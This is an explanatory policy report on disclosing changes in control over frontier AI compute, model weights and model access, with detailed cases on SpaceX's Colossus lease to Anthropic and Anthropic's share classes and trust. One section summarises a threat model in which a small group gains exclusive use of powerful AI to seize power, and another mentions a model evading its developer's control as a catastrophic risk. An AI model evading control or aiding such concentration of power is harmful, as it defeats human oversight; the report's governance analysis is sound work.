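# Disclosing changes in control over frontier AI compute and model access

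## What control over frontier AI means, and why notice of changes is wanted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train them on very large collections of specialised chips, often rented, and sell access to them to businesses, governments and the public. Control over these systems can pass to another party when someone buys shares, signs a lease, grants a licence or amends a contract. The contracts are large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop frontier AI work, cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

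A disclosure rule would require the parties to report when control over frontier AI compute or model access changes hands. No settled regime of this kind exists, though New York comes close. From 1 January 2027, large developers there must renew a filing with the state whenever a frontier model changes owner.

### Three assets, three questions

Compute clusters, model weights and model access can each change hands. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train or run one large model. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Model access is permission to use a model, ranging from typing questions into an interface to holding and modifying the weights.

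Compute, model weights and interface access differ in how easily they can be taken back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical, so their holder can exclude other people, while trained models can be copied as easily as any other file. The owner of a leased cluster can therefore recover it, but a developer who has sent weights to a partner can end the licence without being sure that the copy is gone. Interface access is the easiest to withdraw, because the provider can switch it off. A month's delay in giving notice is thus an inconvenience when a cluster changes hands, but may make the notice worthless when weights do.

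Effective control means the practical power to decide who uses an asset, for what, and when that use stops, whatever the legal title says. To find out who has it, ask:

- Who can start a use?
- Who can stop it?
- Who can hand it to someone else?

Control over a cluster belongs to whoever can schedule a training job, stop it, or sublet the chips. Control over weights belongs to whoever can load a copy onto chips, make a holder stop using their copy (if anyone can), or send out another copy. This test is a drafting aid, not a legal definition. Different parties will often hold these powers, in which case they share control. Control changes when it passes to a different party or combination of parties.

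Suppose Alder owns a data centre full of AI chips, and Birch, an AI developer, rents all of it for ten years. Alder moves the building and chips into a new subsidiary so that it can borrow against them. The legal owner is now a different company, but the answers to all three questions are the same as before. A year later Birch runs short of money and signs a contract that lets an investor, Cedar, decide what runs on four-fifths of the chips and pass that right to its own partners. Control over most of the cluster has moved, although nobody has sold the building or any shares. A rule that required notice only when legal title changed would cover the transfer to Alder's subsidiary but not Birch's contract with Cedar.

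A formal right to stop a company's actions may never be used in practice. OpenAI is the obvious example. It began as a nonprofit and in October 2025 reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of that company for as long as it holds a special class of shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a product release. In the same article, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

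Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a claim, not a fact. An unused authority may still be real, since a committee may have had nothing worth stopping. A notice form could ask for the holder's name and the date the authority was last used or tested.

### What people want notice for

The plainest purpose of notice is to keep safety duties attached to a model when it changes hands, and New York law shows how those duties can fail to follow it. Under New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer is a person who trained a frontier model or began to train one. A firm that buys finished weights and only runs them therefore does not seem to take on the seller's duties, unless it is a frontier developer because of another model. An earlier text of the Act made the buyer the "large developer", with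 all the duties that followed, if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none. The legislature has since repealed that text. The Act still requires the filing to be renewed on a transfer, so the state may learn that a model has moved even if the new holder does not owe it a safety framework.

Notice can also protect commitments that depend on who controls the company. Delaware's Attorney General reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation with a focus on putting safety ahead of financial interests. The resulting terms, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), include advance notice to her office of significant changes in corporate governance. If the safety commitments depend on the nonprofit's control, she needs to know before that control weakens.

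National security officials want to know who is using large amounts of compute and whether that user is a rival state or works for one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 proposal from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, would extend banks' duty to identify their clients to compute providers. It aims to close loopholes in export controls, since a customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, and to give early warning of sudden advances. But a customer whom the provider vetted in January may have a new parent company by June, and a duty to report such changes would keep the provider's information up to date.

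Competition authorities worry about influence that builds up through separate arrangements. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between leading AI companies and large technology firms that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. Minority stakes, exclusive supply deals and informal access to boards can each tie a developer to its supplier without giving the supplier legal control. She adds that a compute supplier may learn a competing developer's technical plans just from billing and board access. On her account, authorities tend to get involved after a young company has locked itself in. Notice would let them see these arrangements while the parties could still change them.

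Changes of control also matter to customers, because a new controller may alter or withdraw the service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats this as a supply risk for governments that persists whatever the vendor's current usage policy is. The paper's remedy is for governments to hold open weights that no vendor can withdraw. Notice is a much weaker remedy, because it gives customers time to prepare but does not reduce the vendor's power.

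### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

The most far-reaching purpose of notice is to prevent a small group from gaining sole use of very powerful AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They expect that few people will have such systems, whereas rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had them.

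They describe access to the most capable AI narrowing in two stages. First, fewer companies remain at the frontier, because training costs rise, because a leader whose AI speeds up AI research pulls away, and perhaps because a government merges the field into one project. These companies would keep their most dangerous capabilities unreleased on safety grounds. Then access narrows inside each company. Security rules shut out most employees, AI systems replace the researchers who once needed access to do their jobs, and a chief executive can demand unrestricted and unmonitored use. By the end, a handful of people have capabilities that outsiders may not know exist. They could develop autonomous weapons without staff who might blow the whistle, hack military systems, or plan a more conventional seizure of power.

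This argument is a chain of conditional steps, illustrated with scenarios, and the authors say it depends on AI capabilities far beyond those of April 2025. It also depends heavily on how long a lead lasts, because exclusivity is brief if competitors catch up within months. The authors reply that once AI accelerates its own development, a lead of a few months could amount to an enormous gap in capabilities. That seems right if the acceleration is as steep as they think, but a short lead is much less worrying if it isn't.

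They want AI companies to share what their models can do, including models that only staff use, and who is using AI, for what and with how much compute. Companies should also disclose the documents that set out how models ought to behave, their safeguards against coups, and their own assessments of the risk. Where full publication would be dangerous, companies should still give the information to several trusted parties: a significant number of employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

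Most of this is continuous reporting about use, which a rule about ownership would not provide. If a chief executive revokes everyone else's permissions, ownership and leases stay the same. But control has changed by the three questions, because the number of people who can start a use has fallen from hundreds to one. A notice rule that serves this purpose needs to be triggered by changes inside the company.

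New York's Act partly meets the need for notice by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But the Act defines catastrophic risk by events such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An executive's private use of an obedient model would not in itself count.

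### The case against

A notice could expose a company's financing or a planned training run, and Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through compute. The usual answer is to tell trusted actors more than the public. Sixteen companies agreed to do this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield (2025) examines in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. The companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or disproportionately reveal sensitive commercial information, and fuller disclosure to trusted actors such as their home governments. This works less well for advance notice than for safety reports, because the mere fact that two companies have filed something together may be the secret.

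Filing also costs money, and broader rules cost more. Vaithyanathan concedes that a standard broad enough to identify dispersed influence will also catch ordinary investment. A developer that raises money every few months and rents compute from several providers might have to file constantly, and an office that receives hundreds of routine notices may overlook an important one. Limiting the duty to the largest assets helps, but misses control that someone assembles from smaller ones.

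Another objection is that a register of who holds which cluster and which weights would give spies and criminals a convenient list of targets for theft. This objection is weak for clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because its power use and physical size show up in grid monitoring and satellite imagery. Satellite imagery does not show which contractor holds a copy of the weights or which administrator can export one, so a register with those details would give thieves new information. The register should include as few of these details as its purpose allows.

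The doubt about whether a regulator would act is harder to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if a record of a decision can change nothing, "the name is decoration". New York has at least taken some steps toward enforcement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its filing portal and that its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson would not say how.

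Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a specific penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, on top of any other penalty under the Act. That comes to $365,000 a year for companies with revenues above $500 million. The section does not let the office delay or refuse a transfer, so the state would need some other power to respond to a notice.

### Who should hear, and by when

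These purposes call for different notice designs. Apart from New York's filing and Delaware's advance notice, the pairings below are inferences from what each recipient could do with the information.

| Purpose | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties stay with the asset | Safety regulator; in New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services | Before the new holder first runs the model |
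| National security | Export-control or investment-screening authority, in confidence | Before weights leave the holder or a new user gets compute |
| Competition | Competition authority | While the parties can still undo the deal, with a periodic return for small stakes |
| Continuity of supply | Customers who depend on the model | As far ahead as they need to switch supplier |
| Preventing exclusive access | Employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and auditors | Continuously, and at once when the group with access narrows |

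A single form sent to one office would not meet the needs of some of the people who want notice. A government customer that needs a year to replace a model wants to hear of a takeover long before the buyer and seller would want the market to know. A security agency will prefer to keep a notice to itself, but Forethought sees a single recipient as part of the danger, because senior officials are among the people who might seek exclusive access.

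## Finding who controls a frontier compute cluster

A company that must report a change in control first has to establish who had control before. This usually takes several documents for a frontier cluster, because one company may own the land, another may own the chips, and a third may be training a model on them. Companies in any of these roles can disrupt the work, but few can choose what the chips run.

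### The layers of a cluster

The table lists what each party can usually start, stop or reassign, and where to look for proof. A particular contract may give a power to someone else.

| Layer | Can start | Can stop | Can reassign | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Connects the site to the grid | Cuts supply, or ends the ground lease after a default | Sells the land, or gives spare power to another site | Deed, ground lease, grid connection agreement |
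| Building | Hands over finished halls | Locks out a tenant that stops paying | Re-lets the halls when the lease ends | Data-centre lease |
| Chips | Leases them to a user | Repossesses them after a default | Sells or re-lets them when the lease ends | Invoice, equipment lease |
| Operator | Opens accounts and schedules jobs | Closes accounts, shuts machines down | Moves machines to another user | Operating agreement, list of administrators |
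| Tenant | Chooses and launches jobs | Ends its own jobs | Sublets, if the contract allows it | Cloud agreement or capacity lease |
| Lenders | Release the money to build or buy | Seize the collateral after a default | Sell it or bring in a new operator | Loan and security agreements |
| Chip supplier | Ships the chips | Withholds spare parts and support | Sends the next batch to someone else | Supply agreement, any guarantee to lenders |
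| Host government | Grants permits and export licences | Orders a shutdown | Requisitions capacity, where the law allows | Permit, licence or order |

The operator is the easiest place to start, even though it comes halfway down the table, because its administrators can close an account or shut down machines immediately, whoever owns them. The next step is to find out whose instructions those administrators have to follow and who can replace them. The cloud agreement usually leads to the tenant, and the operating agreement to the owner. The land, loans and permits can come last because the parties at those layers seldom have a say until something has gone wrong.

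What a party can do with a cluster often differs from what its contract allows. In the Alder and Birch example, Birch rents the whole of Alder's data centre for ten years. If Alder's staff run the machines, Alder can cut Birch off within minutes. Birch would have a good claim for breach of contract and might win damages two years later, but that would be too late to save its training run. It therefore helps to record, for each power, who can use it in practice, who may use it under the contract, and how much notice the contract requires. A landlord who may take the chips back on 90 days' notice has much more control than one who must wait until 2036.

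American counties generally make deeds public, and a lender that takes chips as security normally files a public statement naming the borrower and the collateral. Leases, cloud agreements and lists of administrators are mostly private. An outsider can therefore often identify the landowner and the lender, who matter least from day to day, without learning what the tenant may do. The main exception is when a company sells shares to the public and describes its large contracts in a prospectus. Much of the detail below comes from two such companies, SpaceX and Anthropic, which both went public in 2026.

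Restricting a cluster's electricity can limit its use, even without access to the chips. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic promised in February to reduce its power use at times of peak demand, though it is still working out how its electricity pledges should apply to capacity it leases in existing data centres. A developer that agrees to such cuts gives the grid operator a small say in when it trains. But the operator can't choose which jobs run, so it would be odd to name it as the controller on a notice form.

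### How developers get their compute

Control of a cluster is easiest to trace when the developer owns it. SpaceX has been such a developer since February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. In the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX states that it owns and operates two training sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Together they provide about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power (data-centre companies measure size by electricity). Elon Musk controls SpaceX. He was to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering and can elect a majority of the board.

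SpaceX makes equipment-lease payments to Valor, the investment firm of one of its directors, so some of the hardware described as "owned" may belong to someone else. Ownership therefore needs checking machine by machine.

Most developers rent compute from cloud companies. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report on its draft prospectus quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Up to $86 billion more goes to two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, for Nvidia chips through 2033 and 2034.

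A non-cancellable contract commits the developer to paying, but it doesn't prove that the developer controls the chips. The provider still owns and runs the machines. Standard cloud terms let a provider suspend a customer for non-payment or a security threat. Anyone tracing control would want to know whether a negotiated agreement keeps that right, who decides that a threat exists, and whether the provider has promised particular chips in a particular building or just an amount of capacity. If it has promised only capacity, it can move the developer to other chips or buildings, and the developer may not control any identifiable cluster.

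The suppliers also have other interests in their customers. According to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025), Google had by then invested about $3 billion in Anthropic and Amazon $8 billion. Both companies also compete with Anthropic. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports, based on a leaked filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a rival. A supplier can hold a rival back by declining to sell it more capacity, without cancelling any existing contract.

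Anthropic is moving to lease more directly, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, outside partners supply the land, power and day-to-day operation of the data centre, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Payments on the five-year equipment lease come to $125.2 billion before interest. The operator now works on Anthropic's behalf, so Anthropic should have a better claim to decide what runs on the machines and who may use them. But it now has to deal with a landlord, an operator and an equipment owner instead of a single cloud provider, and a change at any of them could matter.

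The equipment owner is often a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one asset and borrow against it. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, describes one that Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance the new company, which will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

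While Anthropic pays its rent, the new company's ownership of the chips probably matters little, because Anthropic chooses which jobs run on them. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment's financiers will want to sell it or lease it to someone else, and who controls it will depend on the loan documents. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, which could cost it about $43 billion. The chips are Google's specialised design, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that they are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. So there may be few plausible successors, and Broadcom would have a strong financial reason to help find one.

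That financing can also turn lease payments into an ownership stake, which someone who read only the equipment lease would miss. Under a separate deal from March 2026, Anthropic may pay some of its quarterly lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debts that can become shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price.

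The majority owner of a compute site may not control it, as Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of the joint venture that holds the campus, while Meta kept 20%. The venture covers the buildings and their power and cooling, but not the chips. Meta leases the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Blue Owl looks like the controller on a shareholder register, but Meta is the one that can start work, stop it and hand it on, at least until it lets the lease lapse.

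### Who holds how much

No public register lists frontier clusters and their users. The available sources are company announcements and filings, which use whatever units suited the company at the time. Google is a supplier in some and a customer in others. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the terms of a June 2026 agreement under which Google rents chips from SpaceX.

| Supplier | User | Size as disclosed | Source |
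|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | Over 1 gigawatt by 2026; up to 1 million chips | Observer |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | About 325,000 Nvidia chips, on the June 2026 terms | SpaceX |
| SpaceX | Google | About 110,000 Nvidia chips, due by 30 September 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Oracle | OpenAI | $300 billion over five years | Observer |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | 10 gigawatts, announced in 2025 | Observer |
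| AMD | OpenAI | 6 gigawatts, announced in 2025 | Observer |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because some describe running machines and others describe plans for years ahead. The total could also count the same capacity twice if a cloud company uses chips from one of the suppliers listed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, makes independent estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. In September 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus II first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. That is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's figure of about 1.0 gigawatt for both Colossus sites, since Anthropic put the first at more than 300 megawatts. The second site may have grown over the summer, or Epoch may be counting electricity for cooling that SpaceX leaves out. A notice form that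 asks for a cluster's power should specify whether to include cooling.

Satellite images and permits can show that a building exists and roughly how much electricity it could use, but not whose computing jobs run there or who may end the lease. Epoch's estimates of chip ownership have a similar limit, because they count a chip that SpaceX owns and Anthropic uses as SpaceX's. Under a rule about effective control, the ownership figures would help identify which companies to question, but they are poor evidence of which company has control.

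Spending totals are even rougher. International Business Times UK cites a Reuters report of 29 September that put Anthropic's total at $518 billion or more over ten years, and a MarketWatch estimate, about a month later, of up to $807 billion. Then Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases from an amended filing. The totals differ in what they include, such as spending that Anthropic can still cancel. Anthropic did sign new deals in the meantime, but the rise from $518 billion to $895 billion would be a badly misleading measure of how much compute it gained in those five weeks.

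A complete list of contracts would still not show how a developer uses its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. It also doesn't give a breakdown by chip type or any figure in gigawatts. If its executives moved compute from customers to a secret training run, the leases would stay the same.

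### The Colossus lease, before and after

SpaceX's lease of Colossus capacity to Anthropic is unusually well documented because both companies have described it in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies. The lease changed within six months of signing.

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026. It said it would use all of the capacity at the first Colossus site, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, but gave no price or termination terms. SpaceX's first public prospectus followed on 20 May. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which SpaceX put the price at $1.25 billion a month and said either party could terminate on 90 days' notice, with no mention of an initial period. In the amended version of 3 June, SpaceX added the number of chips, about 325,000 across both sites, and an initial three months before either party could give notice.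 It isn't clear whether the companies had changed the contract in those two weeks or SpaceX had merely described it more fully. Either way, a reader of the May text would have thought that SpaceX could give notice at once.

On 28 May, between the two versions, Musk said the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice thereafter, CNA reported. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so his figure roughly matches the June prospectus if it included the notice period, but not if the 90 days came on top of the 180.

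Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), quotes its terms and compares them with SpaceX's. By then the companies had signed and amended several agreements.

| | June 2026, from SpaceX | October 2026, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion after a cheaper start | About $3.1 billion once all capacity arrives, expected in December |
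| Total if it runs to the end | About $44 to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Either side may first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest exit | About November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

Before May, SpaceX could start or stop any job on these chips and give the capacity to anyone it liked. The June terms divided those powers. Anthropic could now decide what to run on about 325,000 chips and end its own jobs at any time, and it kept ownership of its models and data. SpaceX could end Anthropic's use altogether, but only after the first three months and with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also kept the power to give the capacity to someone else, and it told investors that the structure let it reallocate the chips to its own projects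 if it needed them. It did not mention any right for Anthropic to sublet.

Under the June terms, the two companies shared control of the cluster, with Anthropic controlling what ran on it in a given week and SpaceX controlling who would be using it six months later.

The October terms change the amounts and dates but leave each power with the same party. Anthropic gained some security over the original chips. If the June terms had still applied on 26 October, SpaceX could have given notice that day and had its chips back by 24 January. Under the new terms, it has to wait until at least early April for one agreement and the end of May for the other. The extra two to four months would be useful in the middle of a training run, but SpaceX can still take the chips back long before 2029.

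Anthropic can now start jobs on any chips that the amendments added, where it previously had no rights. SpaceX used to control those chips alone and now shares control with Anthropic, so adding them counts as a change in control. Extending the original lease does not count as one.

The monthly fee doesn't show how many chips that is. Anthropic's June price was about $3,850 per chip per month, but Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,360, presumably for newer hardware. A monthly fee of $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 chips at Anthropic's June price but about 370,000 at Google's, barely more than Anthropic already had. A regulator who knew only that the rent had risen to two and a half times its earlier level could not tell whether the cluster had more than doubled or hardly grown.

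The headline total of $120.5 billion also overstates the commitment. If either company gave notice under both agreements as early as possible, both agreements would be over by the end of June 2027. Even if it paid the full monthly rate throughout, Anthropic would owe about $25 billion from the date of its filing until then, roughly a fifth of the total. International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, published on 20 November after Anthropic had amended its filing, still described the larger sum as a ceiling and gave the same cancellation dates.

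How seriously to take Musk's remark depends on whether SpaceX would want the chips back. It could use them to train Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, and it told the SEC's staff that it could easily redeploy the capacity. Musk also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", which may be sincere but is not among the terms that SpaceX published. However, SpaceX would be reluctant to lose Anthropic's payments. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. Still, SpaceX could probably find another customer faster than Anthropic could replace the chips.

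Anthropic has software that spreads its work across chips from several suppliers, which would make losing Colossus less disruptive. But SpaceX's rent of $3.1 billion a month comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, and figures from Mint and International Business Times UK imply that Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter was just under $10 billion. That bill will grow as other capacity arrives, but in the first months of 2027, losing Colossus would still take away a large part of what Anthropic runs on, at a time when its other suppliers may not be keen to sell it more. This gives SpaceX influence long before it sends a notice. It could ask for a higher price, or for a say in something else, and Anthropic would have to weigh the request against the risk of losing the site.

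The protection also expires without anyone signing anything. Once the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can again take the capacity back on 90 days' notice. Under its lease to Google, either party can give notice after 31 December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX On Track For Worst Day Since Nasdaq Debut* reports that Reflection AI, a start-up that pays SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia chips, has the usual 90-day clause after an initial three months, which ended in September. By June 2027, SpaceX could have removed all three tenants from its clusters and turned the whole capacity over to Grok by giving notice on time. A rule that required disclosure only when the parties signed or amended a contract would not reveal any of this until it was over, but asking for the dates on which each side's termination rights begin would reveal it months ahead.

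SpaceX's later filings would not have helped much. According to Cape Fear Advisors, no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic, and the August report says only that customers may leave after an initial period of "a number of months". The new dates became public because Anthropic happened to be preparing to sell shares. If it had stayed private, outsiders would probably still be relying on the June terms.

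## Finding who controls model weights and access to models

If SpaceX took back every chip at Colossus, Anthropic would lose a lot of computing capacity, but it would still have Claude's weights and could carry on more slowly by loading them onto another supplier's chips. Tracing control over a model therefore requires different documents from tracing control over a cluster. It can also involve more parties, because copies of a model can be stored in several places at once.

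### Five powers over a model

It helps to split control over a model into five powers, since each can belong to someone different. No law sets out this list.

| Power | What the holder can do | Where to look for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the rights | Sell or license the model, and sue people who copy it | Licences, assignments of intellectual property |
| Holding a copy | Run the model on any suitable chips | Storage records, decryption keys, export logs |
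| Changing the weights | Retrain the model, including to remove its refusals | Licence terms, permissions on the training system |
| Deciding who gets access | Admit users, limit them or cut them off | Customer contracts, account approvals |
| Removing safeguards for chosen users | Let some people do what the model refuses to do for everyone else | List of exemptions, and who approved each one |

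Suppose Birch, the developer that rents Alder's data centre, owns the rights to its new model and decides who may use the public version. Alder stores the weights under a contract that forbids it to inspect them. Birch also sends a copy to Dogwood, a defence contractor, which is allowed to retrain the model for its own staff. Dogwood decides which staff use the retrained version and what that version refuses to do. A form with one box for "controller of the model" would presumably list Birch and omit Dogwood.

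In practice, Alder's staff can't read encrypted weights without the key, but chips need decrypted weights to run a model. Some chips can keep the decrypted weights in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. If Birch doesn't use that feature, an administrator at Alder with enough access could copy the weights while the model is running, and only the contract would forbid it. So a form should ask who holds the keys and who can log in to the machines that run the model, because it's too easy to answer no to a general question about whether the provider has access.

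Developers sell access to their models through cloud companies. Claude is available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to a 2026 funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, describes how Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it presumably also means the developer relies on Amazon to delete the copy when their contract ends.

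A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of these powers. It may still own the rights, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Most frontier developers keep their best weights private and initially hold nearly all five powers themselves. For those models, the next step is to find out who controls the developer.

### Anthropic's founders, trust and investors

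Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company has five classes of shares, and only Class A was on sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
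| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote decides ordinary shareholder business and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Founder LLC's share always carries 50.1% of that vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote inside the LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the share, though some decisions need a larger one. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote, provided there is a quorum.

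Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore doesn't control the 50.1% by himself. But any four of the seven founders can normally win a general vote even if the other three and every outside investor oppose them. The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, so all seven acting together would have about 61%. Amodei's figure includes 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds but that he may vote under irrevocable proxies. Because of such proxies, a register of owners can differ from a register of voters, though these shares are a tiny fraction of the total.

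The founders' share has no expiry date, but it starts to lapse if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

Control of Anthropic can become more concentrated without any change in the share register. Financial Express reports that each "continuing founder" gets a vote in the LLC. If four of the seven left and the ordinary majority rule still applied, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the general vote. A notice rule for Anthropic would need to cover membership of the LLC as well as ownership of the share.

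#### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It doesn't run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to elect directors who were willing to dismiss him, and those directors would need a majority on the board.

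The trust fills four of the seven seats, but one of those four carries an additional approval requirement, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. Anyone drafting a notice rule would want to know who gives that approval, because that party may decide whether the trust has a majority.

A vacancy can have the same effect. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, according to a forum comment by Ewan Kingston that quotes the announcement. But by 7 October one of the trust's seats was empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. The trust still had the right to appoint a majority,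 but if the board had split along those lines, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. A disclosure form that covered only appointment rights would have wrongly shown the trust in control of the board that month.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee. Zinner adds that one of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. With four trustees in office, three could choose the fifth, which is another change that would not appear on any share register.

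#### Who can override the trust

People have argued for years about whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist shareholders. While the trust's terms were still secret, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors had the right to terminate it. loops found no such override in the company's charter, which required the trust's own consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

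Anthropic has since filed that agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). According to the newsletter thezvi's interpretation, the October filing allows the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

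If that reading is right, Anthropic's founders and employees can remove the trust, but public investors can't. The trust would then be a stronger check on outside shareholders than on the founders, who are most likely to want to release a model that the trust's directors oppose. The founders would still need the employees' support, and staff who have pledged their shares to charity may be reluctant to give it. A regulator should ask for the exact majority required and the text of the clause, since a small change to either could alter who has final control.

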